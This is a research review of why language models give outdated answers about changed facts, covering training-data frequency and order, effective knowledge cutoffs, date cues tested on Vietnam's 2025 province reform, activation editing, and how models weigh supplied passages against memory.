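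Frequency is a weaker guide to individual facts. Liu and colleagues predicted that the model would recall a fact if it appeared in enough documents, and they were right for 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language. For English, the best threshold was 108 documents, which gave 82% accuracy. That is hardly better than predicting success every time, because the model recalled about 80% of the facts.

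Even so, the threshold suggests a rough way to tell whether a model that gives an outdated answer has learned the current one. B is named in 500 documents, well above the threshold of 108, so a model like this has probably learned B's name and still gives A's because sixteen times as many documents name A. If only 20 documents named B, the model might not have learned the name.

Larger models need fewer mentions of a fact to recall it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 of the models. But size alone would not determine which of two competing answers a model gives, because A still appears sixteen times as often as B when a larger model is trained on the same text.

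Both studies are correlational, and neither compares the old and new versions of one fact. Counting documents that contain both names is also a poor measure for changed facts, because "B succeeded A as mayor" counts for both A and B, and "former mayor A" counts for A. Searches for exact wording, by contrast, miss the same fact in other words, as Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?* A search for names alone could also miss many mentions. *LMEnt* (2025) indexes about 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities, and 310 million of them involve working out what a word such as "she" or "the mayor" refers to.

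Frequency also matters when a user supplies a passage that contradicts the model's memory, although *Memory vs. Context?* found that the effect varies between models.

### Why models know little about the last months before a cutoff

People keep writing about a change for years after it happens. Suppose the documents about a change appear evenly over four years. When training data collection stops, half of those documents would exist for a change that happened two years earlier, but only about 6% for one that happened three months earlier.

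Old pages also stay online. Pretraining text comes largely from snapshots of the web, and each snapshot is dated by when software collected its pages, not when people wrote them. A page from 2018 that stays online can appear in each yearly snapshot from 2020 to 2024, while a page from late 2024 appears in only one of them. Developers try to remove duplicates, but slightly different copies can remain.

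A model's *effective cutoff*, the date up to which its knowledge is reasonably complete, can be well before its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng and colleagues measured this by checking which month's version of Wikipedia articles a model predicted best. RedPajama-7B, with data up to June 2023, best predicted the June 2019 versions. The Pythia models lagged by only six months. Cheng and colleagues attributed the lag to duplicates that were not removed and to old content in new web snapshots. Van Adrichem and colleagues later applied the method to newer models and found a lag of 55 months for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

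*Set the Clock* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from questions and answers. Models were often more accurate about years well before their cutoff than about years close to it.

Both methods have successors. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. The same language model scored each of the tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the scores dropped. The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

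| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Dates at which scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
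| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

The developer's stated cutoff is more reliable than asking the model, but the model's knowledge can be patchy for a long period before that date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Some of the drops reflect training to decline rather than missing knowledge, since the model declined 95% of the questions about the final period.

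At least a dozen models from nine companies show the February 2023 drop, and it seems unlikely that they all changed their training data at the same point. Harder questions after that date, or a change in the web text that the companies share, could also produce the drop. A common cause of this kind is more plausible here than separate training phases, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation when a model shows multiple drops.

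These questions are also easier in one respect than questions about changed facts, because older text contains no conflicting answer to "On what date did this actor die?", while it does name the previous mayor. A model could do well on *LLMLagBench* up to its stated cutoff and still give outdated answers about changes from the year before that cutoff.

Van Adrichem and colleagues use verb tense instead. They gave base models the words "In 1960 there", and the same words with other years, and looked for the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more probable than "was" or "were". Across 13 models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method.

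This makes verb tense the better way to find out when a model's data end, but the Wikipedia method may be more informative for tracing outdated answers. The smaller OLMo 2 model switches tense at 2023, the year its data end, but its facts are mostly out of date. It best matches Wikipedia as of October 2018, and it was one of the two models that gave current answers to only 4% of the "most recent" prompts.

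A tester who compares the date of each change with the model's stated cutoff should treat the year or more before that cutoff as doubtful.

### Whether count or order matters more

Developers normally shuffle training text, which mixes old and new statements. If the text were in date order instead, the 500 documents naming B would come last, and the model might answer B even though they are outnumbered.

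Zhao and Zhu tested this with 25,000 fictional people, each described in 1,000 records dated from 2000 to 2024. A typical person changed university and field of study three times, and employer and employer's city ten times. The last employer thus accounts for about a tenth of a person's records, not far from B's 6%.

A model with 110 million parameters was trained on these records in random order, with dates on half of them. It gave the latest value for 25% of questions that didn't specify a date. This is roughly consistent with the frequency argument. If changes come at random points, a model that always gave each person's most common value would be right about 17% of the time on the details that change.

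They then trained this model further on records it had already seen. Accuracy on the latest value rose to 93% when each person's undated records came in date order, but was 22% when the same records were shuffled. In the software experiment, where training started from scratch, keeping the last four versions in order raised accuracy from 26% to 98%. The counts were identical within each comparison, so the order caused the difference.

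The likely reason is that nearby records in ordered text rarely contradict each other. In date order, 99% of consecutive records about the same person agree, compared with about 20% when the records are shuffled. Within a stretch of ordered text, knowing the year therefore improves predictions by at most 0.01 bits per record, against 0.69 bits in shuffled text. Training on ordered text does little to teach the model to use the year, and each new value replaces the last.

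Models trained purely in date order did badly on questions about earlier years. Zhao and Zhu avoided this by shuffling the older date-labeled records and putting only the recent ones in date order, which gave high accuracy on questions about both earlier and recent years.

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained 6-billion-parameter models on real web text, either in date order or shuffled. They tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions about facts that change, and each question stated the year. The shuffled model was most accurate for 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024, although its training data included web snapshots through 2024. Shuffled models trained on less of the data had nearly the same pattern of accuracy across years, as one would expect if the mix of data matters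 more than the volume. Models from other developers, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, were also less accurate for recent years. Within a model family, larger models were more accurate across all years, but their accuracy still declined for recent ones.

The ordered model was instead most accurate on the year just before its data ended, and it lost some accuracy on older years. Differences in the data may explain part of this result, because the ordered model's snapshots cover 2018 to 2025 and the shuffled model's cover 2020 to 2024, which gave the ordered model an extra year of writing about 2024. But versions of the ordered model whose data ended earlier were also most accurate just before their own endpoints, so the extra year is probably not the whole explanation.

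Training in date order falls well short of solving the problem, however. Given the right answer for 2024 and a wrong one that was typically correct for a different year, the model trained in date order chose the right one only about 58% of the time. Frequency also still mattered. Without options to choose from, the model scored about 0.4 out of 1 on the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 on the less popular half. Order seems to influence which version of a fact the model favors, while frequency limits how well it learns any version.

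Ordinary training shows hints of the same effect. OLMo 2 was trained first on a large general collection and then on a smaller, selected one. Between the two stages, the year at which its verbs switch tense moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Counts of tenses in the second collection alone imply 2023 or 2024, so this later collection had more influence than its size would suggest. The two collections also differ in quality, which could account for part of the shift.

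Traces of the order in which a model saw its training data can also survive shuffling. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was trained in six stages, its internal activations revealed which stage a piece of text came from. After 30 more passes over all the data in random order, a simple classifier could still tell earlier from later material 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That doesn't mean the model uses this information in its answers.

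An older approach attaches dates to the text instead of sorting it. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) found that a model pretrained this way could later be updated with new text in one-thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain it from scratch, without losing the older facts.

None of these experiments varies count and order separately. Zhao and Zhu show that order can overcome a deficit of about ten to one in a small model and a fictional world. Their further training included roughly 18 undated records of each person's last employer. The experiments don't test whether five records would have been enough, whether order could overcome a deficit of a thousand to one, or how long the advantage from order lasts if training continues on shuffled text that repeats the old fact. The 22% result suggests the advantage might not last long.

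### Other advantages of the old holder

Suppose a test finds that a model is more likely to name a former mayor as the current one when more training documents mention that person. The number of documents may not be the cause, because long-serving mayors differ from new ones in other ways. They are more famous, so the training data also covers their careers and families. Their names also appear in documents about their successors.

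Writers have also described outdated facts in more varied ways, and variety may matter more than repetition. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on new facts and then asked questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others. Eight times as much training on one repeated sentence did not improve accuracy on these questions, but the same amount of training on 24 different prompts about the fact narrowed the gap in accuracy. If most of B's 500 documents are copies of one press release, they may help the model learn B much less than 500 varied documents would.

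The evidence doesn't clearly show that a steady presence over many years is an advantage in itself. Su and colleagues used eight models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024, to measure how much the probability of 16,239 benchmark questions and answers varied between years. By the end of their training, six other models were 7.3 points more accurate on the items that varied most than on those that varied least. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the gap to 1.4 points. The items were standard questions about science and common sense, not facts that had changed.

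Contradicting an established fact does not always put a new fact at a disadvantage. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) inserted invented facts into a model and then continued training it on other material. Those that conflicted with what the model had already learned lasted longer than mundane or random ones. However, the later material did not keep repeating the old version, as ordinary web text would.

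An experiment with fictional mayors could separate these influences. The experimenter would choose at random which of two invented names belonged to the earlier mayor, and give both names the same number of wordings and the same amount of biography. The ratio of old to new statements (say 1 to 1, 16 to 1 and 1,000 to 1) could then be varied independently of whether the new statements came last or were mixed in with the old. If the model's answer to a question with no date followed the ratio when the statements were mixed but not when the new ones came last, fame and wording could not explain the result.

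## Asking with a date to bring out the newer fact

If a model has learned both mayors' names and gives the old one, changing the question may be enough to get the new one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this situation *parametric temporal conflict*. It is an intra-memory conflict in which one of the two answers has replaced the other. For a question $q$ and a date cue $c$, the definition has two parts:

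$$P(\text{old} \mid q) > P(\text{new} \mid q)$$

$$P(\text{new} \mid q, c) \gg P(\text{old} \mid q, c)$$

The model favors the old answer when the question has no date and clearly favors the new one when it has a date. For dated questions, the experiments require only that the new answer score higher, by any margin.

A model that has learned neither name could pass both conditions by luck, because it still ranks one above the other. Hossain and colleagues therefore add a *recovery filter*, which keeps a record only if the model, given the dated question, assigns the new name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or a probability of about 5% per token.

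### Conflict in four base models

The test set contains 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one office-holder directly succeeded another between 2010 and 2024. The offices are head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each case has a plain question ("Who is the head of state of France?") and a dated one ("As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?"). Hossain and colleagues compared the probabilities that four base models gave to the two office-holders' names.

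| Model | Records that pass the filter | Of these, in conflict | Conflicts reversed by a date prefix | Reversed by patching one layer | Reversed by the date-direction edit | Reversed by a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

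A record only counts as a conflict if one dated wording ("As of 2013, who was...") already brings out the new name. The prefix "In 2013:" is a second dated wording, so the 61% to 81% in the date-prefix column is how often the new name appears again with that prefix. It is not the share of all outdated answers that adding a date would fix.

That share is much smaller here. On the full set, the models preferred the old name for 53% to 54% of records, about what a model that knew neither name would do. The dated question reversed only 5% to 14% of those preferences, and it also switched some records from the new name to the old one. For Llama, 7.3% of all records moved from the old name to the new one, and subtraction implies that 2.8% moved the other way. So these models can hold both facts, but most of their outdated preferences seem to reflect missing knowledge.

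Conflicts were most common for heads of state, affecting 7% to 24% of records depending on the model. Of the 1,287 records in conflict for at least one model, only six were in conflict for all four, so a list of problem questions from one model is of little use for another.

The experiment compares two candidate names, but users see whatever the model writes. When Hossain and colleagues let the base models answer freely with a date prefix, the models gave the new name in only 1% to 15% of conflict cases. Many outputs were sentences like "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Models trained to follow instructions are a better test of the remedy, and most of the Vietnamese results below come from such models.

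### Patching and editing the activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, for every token. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another to find out where a difference between two prompts takes effect. Here it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the dated question and save the activations of the question's last token at one layer.
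2. Run it on the plain question, and at that layer overwrite the last token's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the new name now scores higher than the old one.

Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers. At the best layer it reversed 72% to 85% of conflicts, and several neighbouring layers did nearly as well. This shows that information from the date reaches the end of the question in the upper layers and is enough to change the preference there. It is weaker evidence about which layers determine the preference between the two holders. Llama's best layer is its last one, where the activations are almost a prediction of the next word, so copying them is close to copying the answer.

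The single-direction edit asks whether one fixed change works across many questions. Hossain and colleagues took the activations for each dated question, subtracted those for the plain version, and averaged the differences for each type of office. Call the average $\Delta$. They then added a multiple of it to the activations $h$ of a plain question:

$$h' = h + \alpha\Delta$$

On places and organisations absent from the data used to build $\Delta$, the edit reversed 32% to 54% of conflicts. It also had a large side effect, changing the preferred name in 15% to 21% of comparison cases without a conflict.

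Any large enough disturbance might reverse a close preference, so the key comparison is with a random direction of the same length. The date direction reversed twice as many conflicts as the random one in the smaller Qwen model, and about three and a half times as many in the larger. The gap was only 5 percentage points for Mistral and 7 for Llama, and this comparison included records used to build $\Delta$, which favours the date direction. The evidence that the date direction has more effect than a random one is therefore good for Qwen and weak for the other two. The random direction still reversed 18% to 31% of conflicts, which suggests that many of these preferences were close to begin with.

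Hossain and colleagues tried to detect conflicts automatically, but failed. They trained a probe to recognise conflicts from the activations for the plain question, and on new subjects it scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At the threshold they used, it found 3% to 23% of the conflicts. The probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained did far better, but it predicted whether a fact had changed since the cutoff, not whether the model had also learned the replacement.

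Without a working way to detect conflicts, an operator has to add the date to every question, or to every question of some kind. Judging whether the date helps then also means measuring its effect on questions where no conflict exists.

One alternative is to change which year's answer the model gives by default. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions with their 2022 answers, choosing questions the model already answered correctly at least some of the time. With no date in the question, this improved its score on 2022 answers by up to 62% in relative terms. Fine-tuning worked better than a prompt that combined "as of year 2022" with five worked examples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

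### Vietnam's 2025 reform as a test

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards (communes, urban wards and townships) with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen built *ViAdminShift* around this reform. An official conversion table gives the right answer for every old address, and places the reform did not change serve as controls.

A typical question is which province Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu is in. Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu has merged into Ho Chi Minh City, which is now the answer. Of the 63 old provinces, 29 were each merged into a province with a different name, and the names of the other 34 are still in use.

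Phan and Nguyen asked each question in three forms: with no cue, with "as of" followed by a month and year, and with "after the 2025 reorganisation". The month and year were close to those of the tests, in late 2026, and probably later than most of the models' training data, so the models had to extrapolate.

Before scoring the final test, the researchers checked whether each model knew the new provinces, so that they could tell outdated answers from missing knowledge. A model passed if it gave only the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question named the reform. At least 20 of the 67 models passed. Of the 26 models that the researchers ran on their own machines, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

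The gate isn't perfect, because a model can guess which provinces merged when the question mentions a reorganisation. MiniMax-M3 went from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reform. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models that seemed to be guessing all stayed at 8% or below. A model that barely passes the gate might be guessing too. Giving only a date is the cleaner test because the question doesn't mention any change.

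Of the 20 models that passed, 14 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the questions without a date. When the questions included a date, six of the 20 did so 100% of the time. Those six had clearly learned the new map but were answering from the old one when no date was given. A test without dates would have wrongly suggested that most of them hadn't learned about the reform.

Some recent models often answered correctly without a cue:

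| Model | New province alone, no cue |
|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (its built-in prompt supplies the date) | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% |
| Grok-4.7 | 41% |
| HY4 (Tencent) | 29% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 24% |

The strict score also understates how often some of the Claude models name the new province. Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone or first in 65% of its answers, and in another 30% it named both provinces with the old one first. Fable 5.1 had a strict score of only 2%, although 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually in a note after the old one. A person reading those answers would learn about the change, but a program that keeps the first name it finds would store an outdated address.

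This progress mostly disappeared when Phan and Nguyen left out the old province's name and gave only the ward and district. Nineteen of the 20 models fell back to 11% or less, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave only the old province for 85% to 96% of these questions. The plain question includes the old name, which may cue models that the province no longer exists.

Models were also more accurate on the main facts of a reform than on its details. GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 named the successor of all 29 vanished provinces without any cue, but they gave the correct new ward only 40% to 65% of the time, even when the question named the reform. Several other models gave the correct new province for 68% to 84% of wards, but the correct new ward for at most 4% of those that were renamed.

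### Where to put the date

Many systems supply today's date in the *system prompt*, the instructions that an operator or provider places before the conversation. Phan and Nguyen tested whether this brings out the newer fact for 80 affected wards, using the questions that leave out the province. They also tried the same date in other positions, and compared models with and without *reasoning*, the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. The figures are for answers that give only the old province.

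| Where the date appears | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models; Claude Opus 4.7 31%, Sonnet 5.5 19% | GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 70–78%; GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer 29–49% |
| "As of..." at the start of the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; Sonnet 5.5 1% | 0% for seven of eight models; Muse-Glimmer 31% |
| Earlier turn of the conversation, or a tool result | 69–99% for six models | GPT-6-Luna 29%, when told to call the date tool |

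With no date, the models in the main comparison gave only the old province for 78% to 100% of these questions, so putting today's date in the system prompt changed little for most of them. Putting the date in the question had a much larger effect. For GPT-6 without reasoning, moving it from the system prompt to an "as of" phrase in the question cut the share of answers giving only the old province by 74 percentage points.

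The date's position and wording both affect the result. Moving the sentence "Today is..." into the question, with no other change, improved six of eight models by 14 to 76 points. An instruction in the system prompt to answer "as of" the date helped only three models and made GPT-5.6-Terra 12 points worse. For every model, the better of the two versions with the date in the question did at least as well as any other arrangement.

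Reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. On plain questions that included the old province, Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province 51% of the time with reasoning off and 9% with it on, because with reasoning it more often named both. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a date it has been given. Claude Haiku 5.5 went from 20% to 94% on dated questions when reasoning was turned on.

Software agents often have a tool for looking up the date. When Phan and Nguyen gave six models this tool without telling them to use it, five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province each time.

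To explain why a model would ignore a date in the system prompt, Phan and Nguyen suggest that such a date may set when "now" is, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. An experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues fits this idea. They put "The current year is...", with 351 different years, in the system prompt of a small model trained with such prompts. When asked for the year, the model repeated the right one 95% of the time, but its verb tenses, which show the year it implicitly treats as the present, matched that year in only 2% of cases. In nine newer models, the tenses matched for at most 53% of the years. A model can thus state the date correctly while much of its behaviour remains as it was after training. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the experiment tested tense rather than facts.

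A date in the system prompt can still affect a model's answers. On the questions that include the old province, Opus 5.5 gave only the old answer 6% of the time with no date, but at least 80% of the time when the system prompt gave the date as January 1, 2025. An outdated date in a configuration file could therefore make a newer model give old answers that it would usually avoid.

Sometimes a user gives an earlier date on purpose, to get the answer as it stood then. That works for the provinces, but getting a model to ignore everything it has learned since is harder. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), telling non-reasoning models to act as if their knowledge ended earlier suppressed only about 19% of knowledge causally related to a later event. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports better results when the model first recalls relevant knowledge, especially for this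 indirectly related knowledge. Whether recalling first also helps a model find the newest answer is an open question.

All the placement results come from one reform, most of them from 80 wards in 24 provinces, and Phan and Nguyen ran these comparisons after seeing their main results. Wards from the same province share an answer, so they are not independent. A result of 0 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and differences under about 20 points may be noise. The difference between putting the date in the question and putting it in the system prompt is well above that for most models, but not for HY4, which improved by 8 points. Phan and Nguyen repeated the comparison without reasoning for six models, on 300 wards from all 29 vanished provinces. "As of" in the question again beat today's date in the system prompt for every model, by 12 points for HY4 and as much as 76 for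 GPT-6.

### Does the question invite the old answer?

A question that names an abolished district uses terms from the old map. Someone who asks for the province of "Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district" might be filling in an old form, and the old province is correct on that map. On this view, the models are answering the question as worded, and adding a date works because it makes clear which map the question is about.

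Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards by their post-reform names, without mentioning a district. Of these names, 120 had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of those 120, Haiku 5.5 for 49%, and Muse-Glimmer without its built-in date for 57%. Mention of an abolished district can't explain these answers, but some ambiguity remains because each name could refer to either the old ward or the new one.

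The objection is much stronger for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They named the new province first for 85% to 93% of the post-reform names, and gave only the old one for at most 1%. Their old answers to the other questions probably do result from the old-fashioned address. Those answers are then less of a factual error, but a delivery company that feeds in old customer records would still get old provinces back.

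Adding a meaningless prefix tests whether any extra words at the start would help. On the questions without a province, it added at most 5 points to the strict score. The word "currently" worked as well as a date for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which then named the new province first in 92% to 100% of answers. On the questions that include the province, though, the meaningless prefix raised Opus 5.5 from 65% to 92% on that measure and Sonnet 5.5 from 58% to 78%. Part of the apparent benefit of a date on those questions is unrelated to time, so a tester needs a meaningless prefix as a comparison.

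### What a date costs

A cue that things may have changed can make a model change answers that were right. When the question mentioned either the date or the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 moved wards into a neighbouring province even though the wards' own province had kept its name. Their accuracy on these controls fell by 18 to 21 points when the question included the province and by 22 to 28 when it didn't. Other models were steadier. With either cue, accuracy on the province controls stayed within 3 points of its uncued level for DeepSeek, for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, and for every Claude Sonnet, Opus or Fable model that passed the gate.

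A model can pass one set of controls and fail another. On questions about wards that had kept their own names, adding a date to the question lowered Sonnet 5.5's accuracy by 22 points and Muse-Glimmer's by 20. Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell by 21 points with reasoning and by 2 without it. The controls therefore have to cover each kind of question users will ask.

Rewriting questions automatically is also risky. When DeepSeek was given the date and rephrased each question before another model answered it, all six answering models gave fewer outdated answers. But DeepSeek inserted the old province as a premise into 7 of the 80 affected questions, and accuracy on the control questions fell by 8 to 12 points.

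Adding a date to the question raises Kimi-K3's score by roughly 80 points on changed addresses and lowers it by 20 on unchanged ones, so it helps overall only if more than 20% of the questions concern changed addresses. A nationwide service would probably exceed that share, since 29 of the 63 old provinces lost their names. A service whose customers mostly live in Ho Chi Minh City, which kept its name, might not.

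Dates also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with each date of 2024 in the system prompt. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by an average of 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on mathematics problems. No date was consistently better than the others.

Those figures are extremes from hundreds of runs. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that changing from one date to another switched a median of 6.6% of items between right and wrong. Overall accuracy moved by only about 2 points because the switches largely cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of items.

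In the earlier worked example, adding a date lowered the score on 200 controls from 180 to 174. If about 7% of answers switch anyway, or 14 of the 200, the loss of six could come from ten switches for the worse and four for the better. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The tester would need more controls, or a second date, before treating the 3-point drop as real.

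### When the model also gets old and new passages

A model that never learned of the reform needs a document that describes it. Phan and Nguyen gave passages written before and after the reform to seven small models that hadn't learned of it and five models that had.

When given only a new passage, the small models answered 71% to 98% of the 1,262 test questions correctly, and 2% to 19% of their answers were outdated. Adding an old passage of the same kind (both from Wikipedia, or both generated from a template) raised the outdated share to between 14% and 30%. Labelling each passage with its date recovered at most 4 percentage points. The five models that knew of the reform gave outdated answers 0% to 5% of the time.

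The kind of text also mattered. On 220 questions that paired a new Wikipedia excerpt with an old template passage, the small models gave outdated answers 32% to 62% of the time, while the other five did so 1% to 16% of the time. Templates state the answer more plainly than an encyclopedia article, which may have made the old passage easier to use.

Having learned of the change may protect the five models from old documents, but they are also larger or come from different companies, and either difference could explain the gap. A fairer test would compare two versions of one model, one trained before the reform and one after.

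### Choosing and checking a date cue

1. **Find out which dates the model already gets.** Ask the deployed system for today's date several times without supplying it, and read the template that formats its prompts if that is available. Through one reseller, GPT-5.5 knew the date in all seven of Phan and Nguyen's checks, although they had not provided it. Zahran and colleagues looked at eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default, so a tester has to set it and record it.

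2. **Check that the model has learned the new facts.** Ask about a sample of changed facts while naming the event that changed them, and ask again with only a date. If both give the old answer, stop here and supply a current document. If only the question that names the event gives the new answer, the model may be guessing, or it may know the fact and need a stronger cue than a date.

3. **Compare several wordings on the same questions.** A reasonable set is no cue, a meaningless prefix, "currently", "as of" with the current month in the question, and today's date in the system prompt. Include some questions phrased in the old terms and some in the new ones. Start with "as of" in the question, since it has the best record so far.

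4. **Test with the reasoning setting that users will get, and verify it.** Several models in the Vietnamese study reasoned on 79% to 100% of questions despite a request to turn reasoning off. The number of tokens billed usually gives this away.

5. **Run the unchanged controls, and some questions about the past.** Use at least two dates after the change. Count switches in both directions, and read any answer that names both the old and the new holder before the program that extracts answers discards half of it.

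6. **Work out the net gain for the real mix of questions.** If the cue hurts one kind of question, add it only to the kinds that benefit. An operator can sort questions by type ("which province is this address in?") even though nobody can yet detect individual conflicts reliably.

7. **Generate the date at the time of each request, and repeat the test after any change to the model or its prompts.** In the Vietnamese study, even adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" moved individual results by as much as 45 points.

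## Giving the model one current passage that contradicts its memory

If a model never learned that B is the mayor, someone has to give it a document that says so. In the simplest case, the model gets a single current page that names B, with no older pages beside it. One readable page is usually enough to change the model's answer, even if the page is false.

### Why early experiments found stubborn models

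Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started from questions that a model answered correctly when it had the right passage. They replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type and asked again. One altered text stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio,

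$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute.

Versions of T5 with extra training on the question set Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, while those trained on another set, NewsQA, did so up to 75% of the time. Even the Natural Questions versions rarely gave the substitute answer from the passage more than half the time. The ratio of original to substitute answers rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

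These results probably overstate how often a model would stick to its memory when given a real page. The models had trained on many of the same questions with their original answers, and they kept the original answer most often on those questions. The altered passages also made little sense.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models tended to stick to their memory when a passage contradicted it only through a swapped name, but did so much less often when the whole passage was written to support the wrong answer. When they changed "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence about the US capital, ChatGPT still answered Washington. The sentence also mentioned the Washington Monument, so a careful reader might have taken "London" for a mistake. They then had ChatGPT write new passages supporting wrong answers. In one, Néma, a town in Mauritania,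 is the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a government website.

When a passage like this was the only evidence, the models were highly receptive to it. The memories it displaced were fairly firm, because Xie and colleagues had dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading the text it had written to support that answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models follow coherent false passages "almost inevitably".

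Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested something closer to ordinary use, in three steps:

1. Ask the model each question without a document.
2. Keep the questions where its answer is wrong and the real document contradicts it.
3. Ask again with the document, and record whether the model corrects itself, keeps its old answer or gives a new wrong one.

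Across six question sets, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral kept the old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama 2 corrected itself 77% of the time on average and gave a new wrong answer 21% of the time, so misreading the document was a much more common failure than keeping the old answer.

That low rate may not apply to facts that have changed. A model that gets a question wrong without a document is often guessing, as when it names malaria as the disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873 (it was cholera). A passage probably overrides a guess more easily than it overrides a former mayor's name that appears in thousands of training documents. Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnam's provinces is closer to the mayor case, and some of the small models they tested gave outdated answers at a higher rate, even when given only a new passage.

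### When the new page also names the old holder

Kortukov and colleagues found that when the model kept its old answer, the document often contained that answer in some other role. For example, when asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model answered "Beyoncé" from memory. It gave the same answer after reading a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2, the old answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents that did not change the model's answer, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% of all the documents.

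To test whether the name itself caused the effect, they added it after each document, following the label "Unrelated text". Llama 2 then kept its old answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often, and Mixtral 3 to 10 points more often.

This matters for changed facts because news of a successor usually names the predecessor. A model that reads poorly could pick out A from the sentence "B took office on Monday, succeeding A." A test should therefore include some pages that name both people and some that name only B.

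Deleting A's name from the page helps little. When Kortukov and colleagues masked the old answer, models kept it up to 1.8 points less often, but their accuracy barely changed or fell slightly. Most of the answers that changed seem to have become other wrong answers. Deleting the name also removes the explanation that a change took place, which a stronger model might use.

### Crossing true and false passages with stable and changed facts

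Xie and colleagues measure how often models accept false passages, while Kortukov and colleagues measure how often they accept true ones. A model that repeated whatever it read would do very badly in the first experiment and perfectly in the second. A test needs both true and false passages, and both changed and unchanged facts, to show whether a model changes its answers only when it should.

Wallat and colleagues (2026) provide this in WikiRecentChanges, which crosses stable and updated facts with true and false passages.

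| | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Fact updated since training | The model should accept it. Models were correct 51.5% to 83.2% of the time. | The model should reject it, but a change is plausible. |
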